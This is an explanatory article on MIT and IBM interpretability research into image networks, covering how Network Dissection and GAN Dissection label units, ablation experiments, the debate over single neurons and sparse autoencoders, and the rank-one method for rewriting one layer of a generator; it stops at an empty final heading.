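# GAN Dissection and Rewriting a Deep Generative Model: interpreting and editing the units of image networks at MIT and IBM

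## Image generators, their units and how a unit is matched to an object

Between 2017 and 2020, David Bau and Antonio Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators studied neural networks that recognise or produce pictures. They examined whether single components stand for things people have words for, such as trees or doors, and whether a person could use those components to change a network's output. Jun-Yan Zhu, Hendrik Strobelt and Bolei Zhou each worked on two or three of the resulting papers.

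*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way of labelling the parts of networks that recognise images. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), presented at the ICLR conference in 2019, applied it to networks that produce images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), published in the journal PNAS, covered both kinds of network. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) dealt with editing a network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

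The image-producing networks were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, while the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. The photographs need no labels. The generators in the 2018 and PNAS papers were Progressive GANs; a typical one takes 512 random numbers and produces an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A classifier instead takes a picture and outputs a category. The main example is VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

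Both kinds of network consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over a grid of positions. Each filter produces one number, its activation, at every position. In this work, a "unit" (also called a neuron or channel) is one such filter, and its grid of activations is its feature map. Layer 5 of the kitchen generator has 512 units, each with a 16-by-16 feature map, so each activation corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the finished image.

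IBM took part through the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which it founded with MIT in 2017, after *Network Dissection* came out. In April 2026 the two institutions replaced it with the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which adds quantum computing (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, 2026). Bau, Strobelt and Torralba gave the Watson lab as an affiliation on *GAN Dissection*, but only Strobelt did on the PNAS paper. Both papers acknowledge the lab as a funder. The rewriting paper lists MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) and Adobe Research as affiliations, and its acknowledgements thank Strobelt but do not mention the Watson lab.

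### From a feature map to a label

A common way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the images that activate it most and describe what they have in common. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the human description with a measurement. They treated each unit's activations as a rough outline of one kind of thing and measured how good the outline was.

The procedure starts by running an image through the network and taking the unit's feature map. Because the map is much coarser than the image, the program enlarges it to image size, filling in smoothly between the grid points. It then applies a threshold: pixels above it belong to the unit's mask and the rest do not. A second mask marks the pixels that show a given concept, say "tree". The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks,

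$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{|M_u \cap S_c|}{|M_u \cup S_c|}$$

where $M_u$ is the mask of unit $u$ and $S_c$ the mask of concept $c$. Suppose the unit's mask has 100 pixels, the tree mask has 150, and they share 50. The union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, and the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. If the same unit also shares 20 pixels with a "building" mask of 400, that score is 20/480, or about 0.04. The program compares the unit with every concept on its list and keeps the best, here "tree", provided the score clears a cutoff. It adds up the pixels over the whole collection of images, so a unit that outlines one tree perfectly and misses a hundred others gets a low score.

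In 2017 the concept masks came from Broden, a dataset the team built by merging several existing ones. Annotators had marked objects, parts and materials in its images pixel by pixel. They could not do this in advance for a generator's images, which do not exist until the network makes them. From *GAN Dissection* onwards, the masks therefore came from a segmentation network, which is trained separately and labels each pixel of any image. On the project page for the PNAS paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) add that this also let them test a classifier on the kind of images it had learned from.

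The settings also changed between papers.

| Paper | Source of concept masks | Threshold for the unit's mask | Cutoff for a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | human annotation (Broden) | top 0.5% of the unit's activations | IoU above 0.04 |
| Bau and colleagues, 2018 | segmentation network | chosen for each pair of unit and concept | IoU above 0.05 |
| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | segmentation network | top 1% of the unit's activations | IoU of at least 0.04 |

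*GAN Dissection* picks the threshold $t$ that maximises what information theorists call the information quality ratio:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u > t;\, s_c)}{H(r_u > t,\, s_c)}$$

Here $r_u$ is the enlarged feature map and $s_c$ is the concept mask. The numerator, mutual information, measures how much knowing whether a pixel lies in the unit's mask reduces uncertainty about whether it shows a tree. The denominator, joint entropy, is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 when the masks are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. The team chose the thresholds using separate images from those used for scoring.

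The choice of threshold affects how high a unit can score. With the PNAS setting, every unit's mask covers about 1% of all pixels, whatever the concept. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit cannot score above 0.10 even if its mask lies entirely within the concept, and if a concept covers more than a quarter of them, no unit can reach the cutoff. The adjustable threshold does not impose this limit. This is one reason not to compare the two papers' scores directly. A unit in a dining-room generator reaches 0.34 for "table" in *GAN Dissection*, while a well-known airplane unit in the PNAS paper scores 0.09.

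### Where the object units are

In the VGG-16 classifier, units that match whole objects are most common in the last convolutional layer. Among that layer's 512 units, Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they found matches for only 28 object classes but 25 parts, the most of any layer.

In a generator, the middle layers match the most objects. The kitchen generator has 15 convolutional layers, and layer 5 matched the most object and part classes. It had 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. These figures count units, whereas the classifier figures count distinct classes, so the totals are not comparable. The earlier paper found a similar pattern in a living-room generator. Its first layer had almost no matches, apart from two units that tended to match the ceiling. Many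 units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects, and from layer 10 on most units matched edges, colours and materials.

The direction of the computation probably explains the difference. A classifier's last layers lead to a decision about the scene, and the objects in view are good evidence for that decision. A generator turns random numbers into pixels, so any step that represents objects has to come somewhere in between. For the same reason, "detector" is the wrong word for a generator's unit. Unit 381 of the kitchen generator is active where a lampshade will appear, before there is a lampshade to detect.

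Several units can match the same kind of object. Bau and colleagues counted 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables in layer 3 of the dining-room generator, and 65 that matched sofas in layer 4 of the living-room generator. The better units match objects that vary in appearance. For example, the table unit that scored 0.34 covers tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. Which objects have matching units depends on the training pictures. A generator trained on kitchens has units for stoves, while one trained on conference rooms has units for people's heads and bodies.

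The airplane unit is perhaps the best reason to take such labels seriously. VGG-16 was trained on photographs labeled only by scene. Several of the scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", relate to aviation, but not every photograph of them contains an airplane, and no label marked where one was. Unit 150 in the last layer still matches airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, a different collection with labels for objects. The rule "airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeds 23.4" separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence than the IoU because it comes from other images and doesn't depend on the segmentation network.

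A similar test on a generator gave a more mixed result. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished picture will have a large window. But the generator often draws large windows while the unit is inactive, so other units must also be able to produce them, and a correct label for one unit does not fully explain how the network handles the concept.

### Checking the labels against people

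For *Network Dissection*, the team asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels for units in an older classifier, AlexNet. Among the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had few labels for the simple patterns that units match there.

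*GAN Dissection* compared its automatic labels with human descriptions for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Between five and nine people described each unit in one or two words after seeing the images that activated it most, which gave 3,728 descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of those 201 units a confident label, meaning an IoU above 0.05. The label matched the word people had used in 104 cases, and most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second round of raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

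When the method labels a unit that people find clear, the label is nearly always right. This doesn't show that the labels are accurate overall, because these 149 units are 29% of the layer and the accuracy figure excludes the 311 units for which people had no common word.

The method cannot correctly label a unit that matches something missing from the segmentation network's list, and this explains some of the 47 clear units without a confident label. Unit 11, for example, is active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. Bau and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the data, however clear it may be to a human.

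In the five cases where raters rejected a confident label, it is less clear whether the label or the raters were wrong. People labeled one unit "sofa" because its top 20 images mostly highlight sofas. The program labeled it "ceiling" because ceilings dominate across the more than 1,000 images it had counted. The top images misled the people, and the program's label describes more of what the unit does.

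The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human annotation is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. It does even worse on images unlike its training photographs. When Bau and colleagues examined an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms, they found units labelled "sky" and "building". Leaving out the units associated with the least realistic images removed many of these spurious labels.

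### The score and the threshold under later scrutiny

A cutoff of 0.04 looks very lenient. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls it surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even the best example units in *Network Dissection* reach only about 30%, while about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. Two masks of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area, so one is a poor outline of the other. But two unrelated masks that each cover 1% of the pixels would score only about 0.005, so 0.04 is still well above chance for a small object. Bau and colleagues reported that other cutoffs changed the number of labelled units in every network but left the order of the networks stable. The counts are therefore better evidence for comparing networks than for how many "object detectors" a network contains.

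Another problem with the top-activation threshold is that it discards most of what a unit does. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and looked for the best label for each band. A label could be a single word or a short logical formula, such as "black or blue or sky". The labels changed from band to band. Of 128 units they inspected by hand, about 85% matched unrelated things somewhere in their range, whereas an earlier study that looked only at the strongest activations found 31%. They acknowledge that judging what counts as unrelated is subjective. They also studied classifiers, so the result may not carry over to GANs. It is less relevant to *GAN Dissection*, which has an adjustable threshold, than to the 2017 and 2020 papers.

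Their results also suggest that a high IoU doesn't always mean a label is meaningful. The weakest band had the highest average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. Its labels were mostly combinations of colours and very general concepts, and untrained networks produced the same kind of label. Presumably large masks overlap easily whether or not they mean anything. A longer formula can also raise the score by itself.

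IoU has held up fairly well as a measure, though. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 18 measures through two tests. In one they deleted half of the correct concept's labels at random, and in the other they added as many false labels as there were true ones. Either change makes the description worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. IoU was one of only five measures that passed both tests. Showing people the images that activate a unit most and asking whether the label fits did not pass. If a unit is active only on pets, all of those images show animals, so "animal" gets a perfect score even though the unit ignores bears and monkeys. IoU would give a lower score because it also counts the animals the unit misses.

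This weakens the human check in *GAN Dissection*, because its raters also judged from top images. Their approval of 149 labels is good evidence that each concept is present where its unit is most active, but weaker evidence that the label isn't too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Plain correlation between activation and concept was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for IoU. They think IoU probably did worse because it uses a threshold. Turning activations into yes or no loses information, and no single threshold suits every unit.

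*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) partly solves the problem of missing concepts by using a newer type of segmentation network that can find whatever the user types in. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which have no label in the standard dataset, and had been labeled "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts to the list, the unit's label changed and its IoU rose. On a network that classifies birds, the PNAS paper's fixed-list approach tended to produce the labels "bird" or "animal", even with a modern segmentation network. Those labels are of little use because they apply to nearly every picture.

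Even when labels can use any words, the right label can be unclear. La Rosa and Gilpin found that labels based on human masks and labels based on their network's masks shared only 56% of their concepts in the strongest band of activations. Many of the disagreements were small ("CD player" versus "video player"), but some were plain errors, such as storage tanks labelled as arcade machines.

Some recent work does not use masks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests a label by generating images of it and measuring how strongly the unit responds. Oikarinen and colleagues had cautioned that tests of this kind favour labels that are too specific. The 2026 paper also correlates the unit's activation on real photographs with another model's estimate of how well each photograph matches the concept. Neither test measures where in the image the unit is active. That may matter little for a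 classifier, but Bau and colleagues needed the position because they later switched a generator's units on and off at chosen places in the image.

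## Switching units off and on, and the dispute over single neurons

A unit can be active wherever trees will appear without helping to produce them. It might instead handle something that usually comes with trees, such as shade on a wall. To find out which units help produce an object, Bau and colleagues overwrote the activations of chosen units and measured what changed in the picture.

### How the intervention works

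The method in *GAN Dissection* splits the generator at one layer. The layers up to that point produce a stack of feature maps, $r$, and the remaining layers, $f$, turn it into the image $x = f(r)$. The experimenter picks a set of units $U$ and a set of positions $P$, overwrites those values and leaves the rest of $r$ alone. Ablation sets them to zero, and insertion sets them to a high constant $k$:

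$$x_a = f(0,\ r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{\text{rest}})$$

The constant is the unit's average activation at places where the object is present. A segmentation network then finds the object's pixels in both images, and the difference is the average causal effect of the units $U$ on the object $c$:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $z$ is the generator's random input, and $s_c$ is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere. If doors cover 6% of the tested positions with the units forced on and 1% with them forced off, the effect is 0.05. Rare objects would always score low on this scale, so the team divided the effect by the share of positions the object normally covers. If doors normally cover 2% of positions, the adjusted effect is 2.5.

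The harder problem is choosing the units. A layer of 512 units has more than $10^{35}$ possible sets of 20, far too many to try. The team instead gave each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. At a weight of 0.3, ablation leaves 70% of the unit's activation, and insertion mixes 30% of the constant with 70% of the original value. At the chosen positions,

$$x'_a = f((1-\alpha)\odot r), \qquad x'_i = f(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r)$$

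where $\odot$ multiplies each unit's feature map by that unit's own number. Because the weights vary smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can adjust them to find

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert\alpha\rVert_2\right)$$

The last term penalises large weights. The search starts from the units' IoU scores, scaled so that the best match has a weight of 1. The penalty doesn't guarantee a small set of units, so the team kept the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

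In the PNAS paper, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object. This is much easier, but another set of 20 might have a larger effect.

### Trees, chairs and doors

The PNAS experiments used a generator trained on photographs of churches. Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 random images, while the buildings stayed as they were. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

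Where a tree disappeared, the new image often showed walls and windows that the tree had covered. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows. That is possible, but the images alone can't rule out that later layers generate the walls and windows only once the tree signal is gone.

Some objects are much harder to remove. In *GAN Dissection*, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The team hypothesizes that the generator has learned which objects are optional, since a conference room always has chairs but may not have curtains. A simpler explanation is that some objects have more units than others. For example, ablating 20 of the living-room generator's 65 sofa units would leave 45. The two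 explanations are compatible, since an object that appears in every training picture may well end up with more units.

Whether a door can be inserted depends heavily on the surroundings. The team switched on 20 door units at one position of layer 4, which corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the church generator. This often produced a door of a suitable size, style and orientation on a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues found that the change grew through the later layers until layer 12, and grew more on buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a misplaced door.

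The team also used these interventions to build a painting tool, GANPaint. A user picks an object, such as a dome, and brushes it onto a generated image. Drawing turns on the object's 20 units in the area under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. The later layers fill in the details, so a dome painted over a steeple becomes part of the church.

### Removing visual defects

Some units are most active on images with obvious defects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and picked out 20 units whose images had visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. Ablating those 20 units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is better when lower, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired image more realistic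 than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

This is good evidence that the 20 units cause defects, but it doesn't measure how much the generator improved overall. The team computed the FID on 10,000 images selected because these units were highly active in them, so the images were unusually bad to begin with. The improvement across all of the generator's output could be much smaller. For the same reason, the figures do not support the paper's remark that the change "beats state-of-the-art GANs models".

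The search for bad units can be partly automated. For each unit, the team computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst FID were also among the 20 picked by hand.

### What a classifier loses

Bau and colleagues measured how removing units from the VGG-16 scene classifier affected its ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, cut this to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the ski-resort score was still 77.7%.

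Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so chance in the selection doesn't explain the result.

The team chose these units by how much damage their removal causes, regardless of their labels. The experiment therefore shows that each class depends on a small group of units, but not that every unit in the group has a clear meaning. Importance and clear meaning do seem somewhat related, since units that were important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores.

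The same units help to explain adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that a classifier gets it wrong. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the true and false classes.

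### Are units special?

These experiments mostly intervene on groups of units. The claim that the individual unit is the natural part to study is stronger, and some of the team's own evidence counts against it. The kitchen generator can draw large windows while its window unit is inactive, and *GAN Dissection* says that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. Switching on 20 units at chosen strengths is also close to pushing the layer along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, with 492 of the 512 weights set to zero. This raises the question of why researchers should start from units rather than from some other set of directions.

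*Network Dissection* had tested this in 2017. If a layer had one unit for trees and one for doors, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give two new axes that each mix trees and doors. No information would be lost, because the next layer could undo the rotation. If meaningful concepts lay in most directions, the new axes would match about as many concepts as the old ones. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

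This is the best evidence that units are special. It rules out the idea that people can read a meaning into any direction equally well. But it compares units only with random directions, and carefully chosen ones could be more interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, therefore concludes only that units are more interpretable than one would expect of a basis for the layer.

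Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such chosen directions. For each of 682 concepts, they learned a weighted combination of AlexNet's units that outlined the concept as well as possible, and compared it with the best single unit on separate images. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of the concepts. The average outlining score reached its best with about 16 units for objects and about eight for materials and parts. Concepts also shared units. For example, one unit that seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals was useful for sheep, horses and cows.

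Combinations predictably scored higher than single units, since a single unit is just a combination with one non-zero weight, but the gain was large. In networks trained on labelled images, combinations scored roughly two to four times as high. But Fong and Vedaldi also found that for about 82% of the concepts, units with better individual scores tended to get larger weights in the combination. So a single-unit label usually identifies part of the right combination. This fits the generator experiments, where the 20 best-matching units had a strong but far from complete effect.

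### Selective units and accuracy

A different objection is that units with a clear preference may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average for the others. A unit that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. They then ablated units in three classifiers and found that selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In a network for small photographs the correlation was even negative, at −0.43. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

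Zhou, Sun and colleagues, including Bau and Torralba, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. Ablating a bed unit in AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point drop on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

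Almost any change to the network will cause a large drop in accuracy on the worst-hit of 365 classes, so it is essential to compare ablating a unit with ablating a random direction. Zhou and colleagues did this and found that ablating a unit did more damage to particular classes. They also confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. Both papers' results can therefore be right. The dispute was about what the results imply, and the reply makes a convincing case that a unit can matter a great deal for a few classes.

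In the reply, Zhou and colleagues also trained AlexNet while randomly switching off half the units in its last convolutional layer. Single units became much less important to any one class, and far fewer matched a concept, but accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. This limits the claim, because it shows that how well units line up with concepts depends partly on the training method.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) went further, arguing in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has come to rely on, but not whether the network needed such a unit to begin with. In separate experiments, they had penalised class selectivity during training, and the networks performed about as well or sometimes better. This is strong evidence that good classifiers don't need class-selective units, but it doesn't show that these units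 are unused in networks that have them. Class selectivity is also different from matching an object such as a bed.

They complained more broadly that much work on single neurons offers attractive pictures instead of falsifiable claims. They exempted *GAN Dissection*, which they called "a good example" of a stronger, causal hypothesis, namely that changing these units should change these objects. They also proposed comparing the ablation of single units with the ablation of directions that represent the same feature across many units, which is a better test than the random directions Zhou and colleagues used. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit and predictable effects. The door units only partly meet this standard, because switching them on has different effects in different parts of the scene.

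### Superposition and learned directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested why individual units might not correspond to individual concepts. A layer with $n$ units has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction with only a little interference. One of their small models had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept only the two most important, but when they were rare, it stored all five in directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Any single axis then responds to several unrelated features.

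The theory also explains why units sometimes have clear meanings. In a convolutional layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions and can make features more likely to align with them. This is consistent with the rotation test. Elhage and colleagues reported neurons with clear meanings in image classifiers but found them rare in language models, so Bau and his collaborators probably studied a favourable case. The small models don't show how much superposition a real image generator contains.

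By 2025 many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the basic part of a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into single neurons, and cite the PNAS paper among early attempts to interpret them that way. Bau is a co-author, although the review includes a note that it doesn't necessarily reflect each author's views.

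A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{\rho} s_\rho(x)\, f_\rho$$

Each $f_\rho$ is a learned direction, and most of the coefficients $s_\rho$ are zero for any given input. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), again with Bau as a co-author, applied this to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. They learned 5,120 directions for each of four parts of the network, four times the number of dimensions in the activations. Their tool SAEPaint works much like GANPaint, except that the user adds a learned direction to a region instead of switching on units.

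To compare directions with neurons, they generated pairs of images from nearly identical prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and moved features from one image into the other. The learned directions allowed finer changes than neurons did. But the neurons in that model belong to transformer layers, while the church and kitchen generators use convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much learned directions would improve on units in a Progressive GAN.

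Researchers who use learned directions instead of units must also choose how many to learn and from which layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) tries to reduce these choices by learning one list of directions for many layers and all the noise-removal steps, but it still describes the representation of artistic style as distributed.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators and found that some reconstructed the activations accurately but left many of their directions unused. A direction that is active on red dresses will not necessarily turn a dress red, which is the same problem that *GAN Dissection* started from. They therefore tested directions by intervention, on 1,000 edits such as changing a colour or a material. A single direction chosen from a text description achieved up to 86% of the improvement of a method that also uses activations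 from the target image, though they picked the best strength separately for each edit.

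## Rewriting one layer of a generator

GANPaint edits one image at a time, so adding trees to the church towers in a thousand images takes a thousand edits. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues tried to change the generator itself, so that a single edit would affect every image it produced afterwards. They call what they change a rule. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives the example of a generator that puts pointed roofs on towers. The task is to find a small change to the weights that makes the generator put trees there instead and leaves everything else the same.

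### Why fine-tuning on a few examples fails

The obvious method is to alter a few generated images by hand and keep training the generator until it reproduces them. If $G(z;\theta)$ is the image that a generator with weights $\theta$ makes from the random input $z$, and $x_{*i}$ is the altered version of image $i$, this means looking for

$$\theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G(z;\theta_0),\, G(z;\theta))\big] + \lambda \sum_i \ell(x_{*i},\, G(z_i;\theta))$$

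where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\ell$ measures how different two images look. The first term penalises changes to images in general, and the second penalises a poor match to the altered examples.

The larger generators in the paper have about 30 million weights, and the user supplies only a handful of examples, so many settings of the weights reproduce those examples without capturing a general rule. The generator overfits, learning what the examples look like but not where else the change should apply.

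Bau and colleagues therefore changed the weights of only one layer and compared that layer's output, rather than the finished image, with a target. They also let those weights change only along a direction computed in advance. The reasoning behind that direction comes from a much older idea about what a matrix can store.

### A layer as a memory

In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described the linear associative memory. This is a matrix $W$ that returns a stored vector $v$, the value, when multiplied by another vector $k$, the key, so that $v = Wk$. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, adding up the products $v_i k_i^T$ gives a matrix that returns every value exactly. But a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular keys. To store more pairs, Kohonen accepted some error and chose the matrix that keeps the total squared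 error as small as possible:

$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$$

Bau and colleagues applied this to a convolutional layer. The key is the list of activations at one position of the layer's input, for example 512 numbers. The value is the patch of output that this position contributes to, for example 3 by 3 positions with 256 units each, or 2,304 numbers. The layer's weights can be rearranged into a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns that turns the key into the value, and the layer adds patches together where they overlap. The same key tends to match similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, so a key roughly corresponds to a context and its value to what the generator draws there.

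Now suppose a user wants the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. The new matrix should return it exactly and otherwise keep the error on the stored pairs as small as it can. Let $K$ and $V$ be the matrices whose columns are the stored keys and values. The old weights, as the least-squares solution, satisfy

$$W_0 K K^T = V K^T$$

Requiring $W_1 k_* = v_*$ as well adds one term, which contains an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

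$$W_1 K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the stored values altogether. Writing $C$ for $KK^T$, what remains is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

This is a rank-one update, because every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, $d = C^{-1}k_*$. For any input $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda$ times the dot product of $d$ and $k$, so an input perpendicular to $d$ gives the same output as before. The direction $d$ depends only on the context, while $\Lambda$ carries the new content. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used the same update on language models, write $\Lambda$ out in full:

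$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the output the user wants and the output the layer gives now.

The matrix $C$ records how often and how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Bau estimates it beforehand from a sample of generated images. Multiplying $k_*$ by the inverse of $C$ shrinks the parts that many other keys share and preserves the unusual parts. The key for a tower top, for instance, probably shares a lot with the keys for walls and windows. An update along $k_*$ itself would alter the walls and windows too, whereas using $C^{-1}k_*$ shifts the change towards what distinguishes tower tops.

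The derivation assumes that the old weights are already the best least-squares memory. The generator was not trained to be one, and Bau and colleagues call this assumption a hypothesis on their project page. The formula doesn't depend on it, because the same update follows for any old weights if the aim is to make $k_*$ return $v_*$ while changing the layer's outputs as little as possible on average. The hypothesis matters more for the interpretation that each rule occupies its own line of memory.

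### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. It has stored the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, and it returns each key unchanged. So $W_0$ is the identity matrix, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The user wants the key $k_* = (1, 1)$, which currently returns (1, 1), to return $v_* = (1, 6)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, so the common first direction has shrunk to a quarter. The gap in the output is (0, 5) and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives $\Lambda = (0, 4)$ and

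$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by (1, 1) gives (1, 6), as the user wanted. The common key (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), a squared error of 1 on each of its four copies. The rare key (0, 1) now gives (0, 5), a squared error of 16, so the total squared error is 20. An update along $k_*$ itself would add 2.5 to both entries in the second row, producing a squared error of 6.25 on each of the five stored keys, or 31.25 in total.

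The better update gives the rare key a larger error, 16 instead of 6.25. The method protects common contexts partly by allowing larger changes to rare ones, so the average change can be small even when something the generator seldom draws changes a lot.

### Real layers

A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix. It also normalises the result, for example, and replaces negative numbers with zero, so there is no exact formula for $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues kept the direction $d$ and found $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

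$$\Lambda = \arg\min_{\Lambda} \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T) \rVert$$

where $f$ is the whole layer. They also tried a variant, projected gradient descent, which they used for their main results. It lets all the layer's weights move freely towards the target, but every ten steps it discards any part of the change that lies outside the permitted directions.

A user's request normally covers several positions in the image, so it involves several keys, each with its own direction. Using all these directions would make the edit less specific. The team first rescaled the features so that ordinary activations varied equally in every direction, then kept only the one or few directions in which the user's chosen positions stood out most.

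### Copy, paste and context

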